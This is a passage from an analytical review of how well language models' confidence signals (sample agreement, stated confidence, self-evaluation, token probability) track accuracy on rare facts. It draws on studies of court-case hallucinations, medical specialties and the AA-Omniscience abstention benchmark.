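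The 3-point gap between groups for birth years is surprisingly small given how badly the scores fitted Indian and Chinese people. But it is a lower bound, and the tree's groups need not follow nationality. It is also an average, so the error could be much larger for a small group. If all the error fell on one person in twenty, a typical gap of 3 points overall would mean a gap of about 14 points for those people.

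The team then tried to correct the scores. Ordinary recalibration uses a set of checked answers to learn how often each level of confidence turns out to be right, and replaces the score with that rate. Chen and colleagues fitted one correction for all questions of a given kind, and then a separate correction for each of eight groups from the decision tree. The Brier scores for Mistral-7B, on the scale of the formula above, were:

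| | No correction | One correction | Eight corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth years, agreement | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Composers, agreement | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.095 |
| Composers, stated confidence | 0.642 | 0.171 | 0.133 |

A single correction accounts for most of the improvement. It does not address the differences between groups, and for agreement on composers the measured grouping loss rose slightly. Separate corrections helped most where the groups differed most, as with stated confidence on composers. They offered no advantage on open-ended questions about medicine and common misconceptions, where the Brier scores of another model, LLaMA-13B, were slightly worse with eight corrections than with one. An outside user could not copy the method exactly, because the tree uses the model's internal states.

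### Errors that every sample repeats

Even when agreement falls with accuracy on average, it can miss errors that a model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*, testing open models from 2024 on TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. When a model's answer at temperature 0 was wrong, they drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer.

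They then found that semantic entropy was much worse at separating right answers from consistent errors than from other errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, its AUROC was 0.46 for consistent errors and 0.88 for other errors. Across four models and both question sets, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors.

The low figures result largely from how the team selected the errors. A consistent error has perfect agreement by definition, so no right answer can rank above it. A right answer with perfect agreement ties with it and counts as half, while any other right answer ranks below it and counts as zero. If 92% of the right answers have perfect agreement, the AUROC is half of 0.92, or 0.46. The actual value may differ slightly because the entropy came from ten samples instead of fifteen. The selection also inflates the 0.88, which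 leaves out the errors that agreement cannot detect.

A user would need to know what share of all errors are consistent, because the overall AUROC is roughly the weighted average of the two figures. With 0.46 and 0.88, it would be 0.84 if one error in ten were consistent and 0.67 if half were. In the human-checked claims from Qwen3-14B, a newer model, about a quarter of the errors that Zhang and colleagues found drew little or no contradiction from other samples. Using that as a rough estimate of the share would put the AUROC near 0.78.

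The share of errors that are consistent seems to rise with model size. Tan and colleagues counted consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If a small model makes 400 inconsistent and 100 consistent errors and a large one makes 100 of each, the large model is much more accurate, but agreement fails to detect half of its errors, compared with a fifth of the small model's.

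These counts depend on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, it gives that wrong answer 99% of the time, so some errors that look consistent at 0.5 would show variation at 1. Huang and colleagues saw the same effect when they resampled confident errors.

Tan and colleagues did not sort their questions by popularity, so they do not show whether consistent errors are more common on rare facts. They do give one clue about the cause of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. We might expect more overlap if most of these errors came from popular answers in web text that both models were trained on. However, the larger model will also have known some of the right answers, which reduces the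 overlap.

### Stated confidence on little-known products

For recent models, the clearest comparison of stated confidence by popularity comes from product recommendations. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) gave four models the 30 most recent items in a user's history and asked for ten recommendations, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. A recommendation counted as correct if the title existed in the catalogue, whether or not the user would have liked it. The catalogues covered films, local businesses from Yelp and toys sold on Amazon.

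Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 for every combination of model and catalogue, while accuracy ranged from 39% to 99%. All four models were therefore underconfident about films, nearly all of which existed, and overconfident about toys, about half of which didn't exist.

Ravikumar also divided the users by the popularity of one item from their history that he had left out of the prompt. This is an indirect measure, since it describes the user's taste and not the recommended items. For Amazon toys, the results for two of the models were:

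| | More popular items | Less popular items |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large: accuracy | 52.1% | 28.2% |
| Mistral Large: ECE | 0.342 | 0.588 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: accuracy | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: ECE | 0.238 | 0.349 |

The calibration error rose by about as much as accuracy fell, so confidence hardly changed. Adding accuracy and calibration error gives an average confidence of about 86% and 87% for Mistral Large, and 74% and 75% for Claude. Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had similar increases in calibration error on toys. On Yelp the increases were much smaller, and for Llama the error fell slightly.

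The group with less popular items was small. Mistral Large's accuracy was 50.7% over all users and 52.1% for the more popular group. Since accuracy was 24 points lower for the less popular group, that group can account for only about 6% of the recommendations, or about 18 of the 300 users. Claude's figures give the same share. A group of this size is enough to make Mistral Large's drop convincing, but Claude's 10-point drop could partly be chance.

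Ravikumar then tested whether discarding low-confidence recommendations would remove the non-existent titles. He set thresholds meant to keep between 80% and 95% of existing titles. Over 48 combinations of model, catalogue and threshold, the share of non-existent titles fell by at most 1.65 percentage points, with a median fall of 0.02 points, and it rose in 18 combinations. Grading errors may explain part of the failure on the toy catalogue, since the model that checked whether titles existed disagreed with a human on about 22% of the toys the human labelled. But filtering also failed on Yelp, where they disagreed on only 7.5%.

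He attributes the flat confidence to the prompt's wording, which the models may have read as asking how good a recommendation was instead of whether the item existed. When he changed the prompt to refer to the catalogue, average confidence on Yelp rose from 75 to 86 for Llama and fell from 67 to 53 for Claude, while accuracy rose for both. A wording that is better for one model can therefore be worse for another. The audit is also only indirect evidence about rare facts, since a toy can exist without being in Amazon's catalogue.

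### Where the stated number comes from

Stated confidence might be similar for common and rare entities if a model learned it from how people express certainty rather than from what it has retained about the subject. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for evidence of this in OLMo, whose training data are public. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence and the reply. The second set might include a passage about an unrelated topic that uses the word "confidence".

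They then estimated how much each training text had influenced the stated confidence by comparing gradients. A text's gradient is the direction in which training would adjust the model to make that text more probable. A training text counts as influential if its gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient for the question, answer and stated confidence together. For each question, they paired each of the ten texts of one kind with each of the ten of the other, and counted how often each kind had the greater influence across the 100 pairs.

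For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, texts about the question had more influence than texts about confidence in about 44% of the pairs (a ratio of 0.78 to 1). For two 7-billion-parameter models, the shares were about 59% and 54% (ratios of 1.42 and 1.16 to 1). The team concludes that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified, and that larger models are not necessarily better in this respect.

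The result for the largest model fits that explanation, but the method supports it only weakly. When Xia and colleagues left the stated confidence out of the calculation, the ratios hardly changed (0.75, 1.41 and 1.17). They interpret this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the method mostly measures which texts resemble the prompt and reveals little about why the model stated 90% and not 50%. They also acknowledge that matching by shared words can miss relevant texts and that such influence estimates can be noisy. The questions included PopQA, where the ratios were slightly lower than average, but the team did not compare popular subjects with obscure ones.

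Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested nine models and reports that poor calibration of stated confidence was especially persistent on questions about people. In one example, a model said with 93% confidence that Geoffrey Hinton won the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award. The winner was Michio Sugeno. Hinton is one of the best-known researchers in neural networks, so the error fits the view that models are more confident in familiar answers, though a single example can't establish it.

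### Self-evaluation and the power of suggestion

Self-evaluation has its own weakness because the question includes a particular answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) argue in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that a model with little information about a subject tends to accept whatever claim it is shown, which they call suggestibility. For instance, a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

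Since only one of these years can be right, the two confidences should not add up to more than 100%. To look for totals above 100%, Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 TriviaQA questions. For each question, they had the model judge its own answer and several alternatives, one at a time, and added up the confidences. They measured confidence by the probability of the reply "yes", which is a token probability and not a black-box signal. The mean and median totals were higher on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right.

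This supports the idea that models become more suggestible as their knowledge runs out, if wrong answers are a fair proxy for missing knowledge. The effect was not universal, because the model gave many wrong answers a confidence near zero. It apparently could identify some of its guesses as unreliable but rated others too highly. The team did not sort the questions by popularity. If obscure subjects make a model more suggestible, self-evaluation would fall more slowly than accuracy, and sometimes might not fall at all.

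The same idea suggests a correction. Let *f*(*a*) be the confidence in the model's answer and *f*(*d*) the confidence in each alternative, or distractor. The corrected confidence is

$$f_{\text{corrected}}(a) = \frac{f(a)}{\max\left(1,\; f(a) + \sum_j w_j f(d_j)\right)}$$

where the weight *w* is close to 0 for a distractor that repeats another one or does not contradict the answer. Suppose a model gives 60% to its own guess about the Norwegian organist's birth year and 60%, 50% and 30% to three other years. The total is 200%, so the corrected confidence is 30%. If it gives 95% to 1879 for Einstein and almost nothing to other years, the confidence stays at 95%. The correction has no effect on a false belief that the model holds firmly, because it will also reject the alternatives.

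On the TriviaQA questions, the correction lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.24 to 0.17 and raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.85. Wang and Stengel-Eskin improved both further, to an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.88, by averaging the corrected confidence with sample agreement. The two signals apparently carry different information. When the model chose among ten candidate answers, the answer it was most likely to write matched the answer it judged most likely to be right on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

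The results were weaker without token probabilities. In a black-box test on SimpleQA, the set of questions chosen for being hard, GPT-4.1 listed its own distractors and stated a percentage for each. The combined method had a lower ECE than sample agreement alone (0.16 against 0.22), but it was much worse at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.61 against 0.75. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same trade-off, with an ECE of 0.08 against 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.75. Sample agreement alone would have been better for deciding which answers to check.

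The team's test on biographies comes closer to comparing well-known and obscure people. Two small models wrote about 183 people, and the team checked whether a model's average confidence in its claims about a person correlated with the share of those claims that were true. For uncorrected self-evaluation, again measured by token probability, the correlation was 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and −0.08 for Gemma 3 4B. For sample agreement, it was 0.47 and 0.63. Self-evaluation was therefore almost useless for identifying which people the models had written about accurately, while sample agreement was moderately useful. Popularity is probably one reason accuracy varies from person to person, but the team did not test this.

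Self-evaluation may still catch some errors that agreement misses. Tan and colleagues had models judge their own answers as true or false and used the token probability of "true" as the score. Its AUROC on consistent errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 for semantic entropy. Self-evaluation did better on inconsistent errors, at 0.67 to 0.85, but semantic entropy outperformed it on those errors for all four models on both question sets.

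### The signals on the same questions

Ni and colleagues tested agreement, self-evaluation and token probability on the same questions about films, songs and basketball players. They measured agreement by drawing ten further samples at temperature 1 (three for ChatGPT). For self-evaluation, they asked the models whether they could answer the question correctly, so each reply counts as a confidence of 0 or 1. All the models date from before 2025.

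| | Film directors | Song performers | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average confidence in wrong answers** | | | |
| Sample agreement | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Token probability | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| **Answers correctly classed as right or wrong** | | | |
| Sample agreement | 79% | 84% | 67% |
| Self-evaluation | 65% | 66% | 58% |
| Token probability | 82% | 81% | 69% |

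Agreement assigned much lower confidence to wrong answers than token probability did, but the two separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Self-evaluation did clearly worse. The team balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers wherever a model's accuracy was below 25% or above 75%, so guessing would score 50% in those tests. Because of this balancing, the table cannot show whether confidence fell as fast as accuracy.

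The popularity of the subject does not explain why all three signals did worst on the birthplaces of basketball players. Among the questions ChatGPT got wrong, the typical film had articles in 18 language editions of Wikipedia, while the typical song and player each had articles in 7. Yet agreement worked better on songs than on films, and much better on songs than on players.

The kind of question changes along with popularity. A birthplace is often a large city that many players share, so a model can repeat a plausible guess. For the questions ChatGPT got wrong, the player and the true birthplace also typically appeared together in only one Wikipedia article, compared with seven for the song and its true performer. The birthplace averages cover only three of the six models, because the Qwen2.5 models answered too few birthplace questions correctly.

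### Rare facts and hard questions

Rare facts are usually hard for models, so poor calibration on them might be due mostly to their difficulty rather than their rarity. Chhikara's results show how stated confidence changes with difficulty. The last column below is accuracy plus ECE, which approximates a model's average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
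|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 90% | 0.07 | 97% |
| GPT-4o, FaVIQ | 56% | 0.32 | 88% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35% | 0.45 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 75% | 0.15 | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FaVIQ | 36% | 0.53 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SimpleQA | 6% | 0.80 | 85% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 55 points from the easiest set to the hardest, while its confidence fell by about 17. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 70 points and its confidence by about 5. Both models are from 2024, but the 2026 recommendation audit found the same pattern, with underconfidence where the task was easy and overconfidence where it was hard.

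Chhikara also asked the SimpleQA questions with four options, one of them correct, which makes the questions easier. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.04, which puts its average confidence between 70% and 77%. Its confidence therefore changed little, and the calibration error shrank mainly because accuracy rose. The facts were the same in both versions, so rarity alone cannot explain the original calibration error.

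A similar argument applies to agreement. Suppose a signal is "high" for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, for both common and rare facts, and a model is right about 80% of common facts and 20% of rare ones. Then 92% of its "high" answers about common facts are right, compared with only 43% for rare facts, even though the signal separates right from wrong answers equally well in both groups (AUROC 0.80).

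This could explain the gap that Chen and colleagues found between popular and obscure people, and it could also produce a gap between easy and hard questions about equally famous people. To isolate the effect of rarity, a study would have to compare common and rare facts of the same kind that a model gets right equally often.

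## Law, medicine and other specialised fields

Professional fields contain many facts that rarely appear in public text, such as the details of an obscure district court ruling. If scarce text leads to confident errors, models should make many of them in these fields, and they do. But scarcity may not be the only cause, because professional questions also tend to be harder, more recent or more local than trivia questions, and some test designers choose questions because models get them wrong.

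### Errors about US court cases

The most detailed early evidence concerns American case law. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, and the district courts, where most federal cases start. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 with more than 800,000 queries. These models date from 2023, so their error rates don't indicate how often current models make errors.

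On questions that the team could check against legal databases, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The average over these questions rose from the Supreme Court to the appeals courts and again to the district courts. One would expect this if scarce text causes errors, because Supreme Court decisions attract far more commentary than the others. But GPT-4's results for individual questions are less tidy. When the prompt included three worked examples, its error rates were:

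| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Can you quote from it? | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| Which case does it cite? | 83% | 96% | 93% |

The question about which court decided a case is much harder for lower courts. The prompt included the case's citation, which names the series of volumes that published it, and each level of court has its own series. That leaves one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals case and 94 for a district court case. This question accounts for all of the rise in GPT-4's average error rate across the six questions. On the other five, its average error rate fell from 67% for Supreme Court cases to 63% for appeals cases and 58% for district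 court cases. For the other three models, the average on those five questions rose between the Supreme Court and the appeals courts and then hardly changed.

Dahl and colleagues did not count refusals as errors, so GPT-4's error rates do not necessarily show that it had more accurate information about district court cases. The team reports that refusals were generally rare, but the questions about quotations seem to be an exception. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's error rate on these questions was 31% for Supreme Court cases and only 0.1% for lower-court cases, probably because it declined to quote from obscure cases. With three examples, it made errors on most of them.

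A comparison among Supreme Court cases is better evidence about rarity, because the court and the questions stay the same. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by PageRank, which measures how central a case is in the network of citations between cases. Error rates fell as prominence rose, with a sharp drop above the 90th percentile for every model except Llama 2. Citations are only an indirect measure of how much training text discusses a case, and prominent cases may differ from others in age or subject. Still, the amount people have written about a case probably explains some of the result.

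A court's prominence did not always help the models' performance. Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and also did well on the Second, which includes New York. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, although lawyers generally consider it the most influential.

### Sample agreement on legal questions

Three of the four models did not expose token probabilities, so Dahl and colleagues measured confidence by sample agreement. They took a model's answer at temperature 0, asked the question ten more times at temperature 1, and counted how many of the ten answers matched the original. If seven did, the confidence was 70%.

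Across all the questions that could be checked, the ECE was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2, and all four models were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. PaLM 2 got 99.9% of the district court citations wrong but had an ECE of 0.001, because it hardly ever repeated a wrong citation. A user who asked for the same citation twice would therefore have noticed that the answers were unreliable.

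Dahl and colleagues report that calibration was worse for lower courts, but their detailed results only partly support this. The table below shows GPT-4's results on two of the questions. The agreement figures are again estimated by adding accuracy and ECE.

| | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding court: accuracy | 100% | 51% | 17% |
| Deciding court: agreement | 100% | 85% | 31% |
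| Author of the opinion: accuracy | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| Author of the opinion: agreement | 66% | 40% | 40% |

On authorship questions, agreement fell by more points than accuracy between the Supreme Court and the appeals courts, so the ECE improved from 0.45 to 0.36. It was 0.32 at the district courts. By this measure, GPT-4 was better calibrated on the more obscure cases. This improvement would help a user little, since answers with an average agreement of 40% were right 4% of the time.

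When asked which court decided a case, all four models were worst calibrated on appeals courts, the middle level of the hierarchy. About 85% of GPT-4's further answers named the same appeals court as its original answer, but the original answer was right only half the time. Agreement was much lower for district courts, where the model had 94 courts to choose from instead of 13. The number of plausible answers therefore seems to affect agreement at least as much as the obscurity of the case.

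When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, the models also named a few justices far more often than those justices had written opinions in the sample. Llama 2 tended to name Joseph Story, an influential early justice, while PaLM 2 tended to name John McLean, who is better known for his dissents, including the one in the *Dred Scott* case on slavery. This resembles the fallback to familiar answers seen with basketball players' birthplaces, though McLean's case suggests that the answer a model overuses need not be the most famous one. Dahl and colleagues attribute the poor calibration on courts and authors to this over-naming of prominent answers.

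### Contradictions as evidence of error

Some legal questions, such as what the central holding of a case was, have no answer in a database. Methods like SelfCheckGPT treat agreement between samples as a sign that an answer is right. Dahl and colleagues chose not to do this because they had found that agreement overstated accuracy on the questions they could check.

Instead, they drew two answers for each case at temperature 1 and counted how often GPT-4 judged them contradictory. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, however poorly calibrated the model is. To check GPT-4's judgement, two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs and agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with each other.

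In a test of 100 cases from each court level, GPT-4 contradicted itself about the central holding of 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals cases and 77% of district court cases. A contradiction shows only that at least one of the two answers is wrong, so the minimum error rates for single answers are half as high, at about 30%, 42% and 39%, although the paper presents the full contradiction rates as the minimum.

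Checking for contradictions also misses errors that a model makes consistently. When the team asked what happened to a case after the Supreme Court decided it, GPT-4 contradicted itself only 8% of the time, because it tended to reply that the litigation had ended with the Court's decision. That answer is often wrong, since the Court sends many cases back to lower courts for further proceedings.

In another experiment, the team asked the models about dissents by judges who had not dissented. GPT-4 accepted the false premise in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases. PaLM 2 accepted it in nearly all cases at both levels. Llama 2 almost never accepted it, but often because it denied that the case or the judge existed. A lawyer with a mistaken idea about an obscure case therefore could not rely on these models to correct it.

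### Confidence across medical specialties

In medicine, sample agreement showed early promise. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), researchers had Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, answer each medical exam question 41 times. When they withheld the 45% of questions on which its answers agreed least, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%.

Later models did worse on a different kind of test. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by sample agreement because earlier research had found that it outperformed other confidence signals in medicine. The leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident despite low accuracy, and smaller models were even more so. The paper attributes the models' failures to inflexible reasoning, so models can be overconfident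 in medicine even when the facts are not obscure.

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence across 20 medical specialties. They used 100 random questions per specialty from MedMCQA, a large collection of Indian medical exam questions. Six models answered each question and then rated their certainty from 0 to 100 in a separate prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were the best calibrated, with average ECEs of 0.060 and 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude (90.4% against 88.6%) but less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.094.

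Averaged over the six models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about the skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that fields such as dermatology may be overrepresented in the training text, but they did not count how much of the text covers each field. They acknowledge that harder questions or more ambiguous answers could explain the difference, and social and preventive medicine also had the lowest accuracy. Some public health questions may also depend on Indian programmes or statistics.

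Chance also accounts for part of the difference. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence would have an expected ECE of about 0.024, and more if its confidence varied across several bins. The result for skin is therefore not far above what perfect calibration would produce, but the result for social and preventive medicine is clearly far above it.

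A specialty is also a poor measure of rarity. Dermatology includes rare inherited diseases, and preventive medicine includes vaccination, one of the most discussed subjects in health. Boie and colleagues did not separate rare diseases or drugs from common ones, so their comparison does not show how confidence changes with rarity.

### A benchmark of whether models answer

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, provide results for a wider range of fields. Their benchmark, released in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

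GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. One example question in the grading instructions is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court decision. The answer is Faulkner County. The instructions give Polk County as an example of a wrong answer, and a user would find that kind of reply hard to doubt.

The prompt tells models that admitting they do not know is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each reply. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partially correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions. The two main scores are

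$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains scores 0. Such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the paper, because only three had more right answers than wrong ones.

The "hallucination rate" is the share of questions the model answered wrongly among all those it did not answer correctly. It is easily misread as the share of the model's answers that were wrong. The last two columns below, calculated from the published scores, show how much this difference matters.

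| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 guessed more often when it did not have the answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained more and had a much lower hallucination rate than either, so Jackson and colleagues place it among the more reliable models. But it also answered fewer questions correctly, and the answers it gave were wrong about as often as GPT-5's.

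These scores record whether a model chose to answer, which depends on its threshold as well as on what it knows, so none of them measures confidence directly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% confident on 40 questions and 20% confident on 60 others. If it answers everything, it gets 48 right and 52 wrong, with a hallucination rate of 100% and an index of −4. If the same model, with the same knowledge and confidence, answers only when its confidence is above 50%, it gets 36 right and 4 wrong, with a hallucination rate of 6% and an index of 32.

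The best model varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues scaled the scores separately within each field, so the scores can be used to rank models within a field, but not to tell whether law is harder than software engineering or whether models guess more in fields with less text. These differences suggest that the amount of public text is not the only influence on performance, since most developers can collect much the same text.

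### The latest results

Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. In the original paper, Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro then reached 13, mainly because it was more accurate, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44.

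A model's tendency to abstain can change a lot with little change in its knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was only 4 points higher. More training text about these subjects could hardly explain such a drop. It seems more likely that OpenAI changed how it trained the model to handle uncertainty, which would fit the argument that developers can change how much a model guesses by changing what they reward.

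In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of AA-Omniscience without the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so results from the two versions are not comparable. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

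From the published scores, one can work out roughly how two of the leaders differ:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 5% | 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 7% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but about one in four of its answers is wrong, compared with one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. Current models can therefore decline many questions they would get wrong, even on specialised facts. A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show this, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is more impressive because it also answered more than half the questions correctly.

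### Other explanations for errors in specialised fields

Scarce text is a plausible cause of errors in these fields, and the lower error rates for prominent Supreme Court cases support this explanation. It is less clear whether scarce text also makes models more confident when they are wrong, because several other features of specialised questions could have the same effect.

Many questions in specialised fields are hard, and models tend to be overconfident on hard questions. Dahl and colleagues asked whether pairs of Supreme Court cases agreed on the law. GPT-4 was wrong 45% of the time, only slightly better than guessing, but its ECE of 0.32 implies that about 87% of its repeated answers matched. The question requires legal judgement as well as recall, so more text about each case might not have helped much. It also has only two answers, which makes it easy for a model to repeat the same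 guess.

Models can get recent facts wrong because the event happened after their training or because older text still contains the previous answer. If a court overrules a precedent that is described as good law in decades of text, for example, a model could be confidently wrong about a case with plenty of coverage. Jackson and colleagues favoured up-to-date sources, but fewer than 2% of their questions depend on information that first became available in 2025, so events after training can explain few of the errors. In the legal study, the models did best on Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 1969 and badly on both the oldest and the newest. The newest dated from 2015, well before the training of models released in 2023, so the problem was probably that people had written less about them. Recent facts can therefore be hard partly because they are rarely mentioned.

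Rules also vary from place to place. A model that has learned much more about California law than about Wyoming law might consistently give California's rule for both states. There may be plenty of text about the legal topic and about Wyoming, but little that connects them, as with the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. AA-Omniscience is a weak test of this problem because all its questions are in English and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries.

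A more serious objection to using AA-Omniscience as evidence about specialised fields is how its questions were selected. Jackson and colleagues tested each question on models from many leading developers and used the results to make the final set difficult. Choosing questions that models get wrong can make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 1,000 answers and gets 800 of them right. If a test designer keeps all 200 questions the model got wrong and only 50 of those it got right, the model's accuracy on the final test is 20%, while its confidence is still 80%. The effect is weaker for later models, because they don't make all the same errors, but removing questions that have become easy strengthens it again.

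This objection does not apply to the legal and medical comparisons that used randomly drawn questions. However, Dahl and colleagues sampled cases evenly across years and, for the lower courts, across circuits or states, which gives old and little-known cases more weight than they have in most lawyers' work. Their error rates therefore don't show how often a practising lawyer would have received a wrong answer, even in 2023.

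### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

To test the effect of rarity, researchers would need questions that differ in how much training text supports the answer but are otherwise alike. For example, they could take opinions that one appeals court issued in a single decade and ask which of the three judges on the panel wrote each one. The questions would then have the same form, number of possible answers, period and jurisdiction. The researchers would have to draw the cases at random before testing any model, so that its failures could not influence the choice.

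Researchers could use OLMo and sort the court cases by how often each case and its judge appear together in the model's training data. A medical version could ask which gene causes each of several inherited diseases, and compare diseases that appear with their genes in thousands of documents with those that do so in only a few. Sorting by specialty, or by how many patients have the disease, would not be enough, because researchers have written a great deal about some very rare diseases.

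The prompt and temperature would also have to stay the same, and each signal would need its own test. To check difficulty, the researchers could repeat the questions with the relevant document in the prompt. If a model still named the wrong judge when given the opinion, missing knowledge would not explain the error.

Accuracy would still be higher for well-documented cases, which affects calibration, so the researchers should also look at the wrong answers separately. Suppose that 20% of the wrong answers about well-documented cases have agreement above 0.9. If the share is also 20% for poorly documented cases, scarce text makes errors more common, but each error is no more likely to have high agreement. If it is 40%, wrong answers about obscure cases are both more common and harder to detect.

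## How much better the signals could become

A user can remove errors by discarding low-confidence answers, but if right and wrong answers have similar confidence, this also discards many right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, suspect that developers will never fully eliminate this tradeoff. They argue that models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts, and have improved much less at distinguishing the facts they have stored from those they haven't.

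### What weak discrimination costs

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to estimate how many right answers are lost when low-confidence answers are discarded. They gave right answers mostly high confidence and wrong answers mostly low confidence, with a large overlap, then recalibrated the scores almost perfectly. The AUROC was 0.71. When they raised the confidence threshold until only 5% of the questions had a wrong answer, they lost 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28%, and it would fall below 5% only at about 0.95.

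The 5% error rate is a share of all questions, including those the model now declines. Out of 100 questions, the model in the simulation still answers 36 correctly and 5 wrongly, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. Lowering that 12% to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers, although a result this extreme depends heavily on the assumed distributions.

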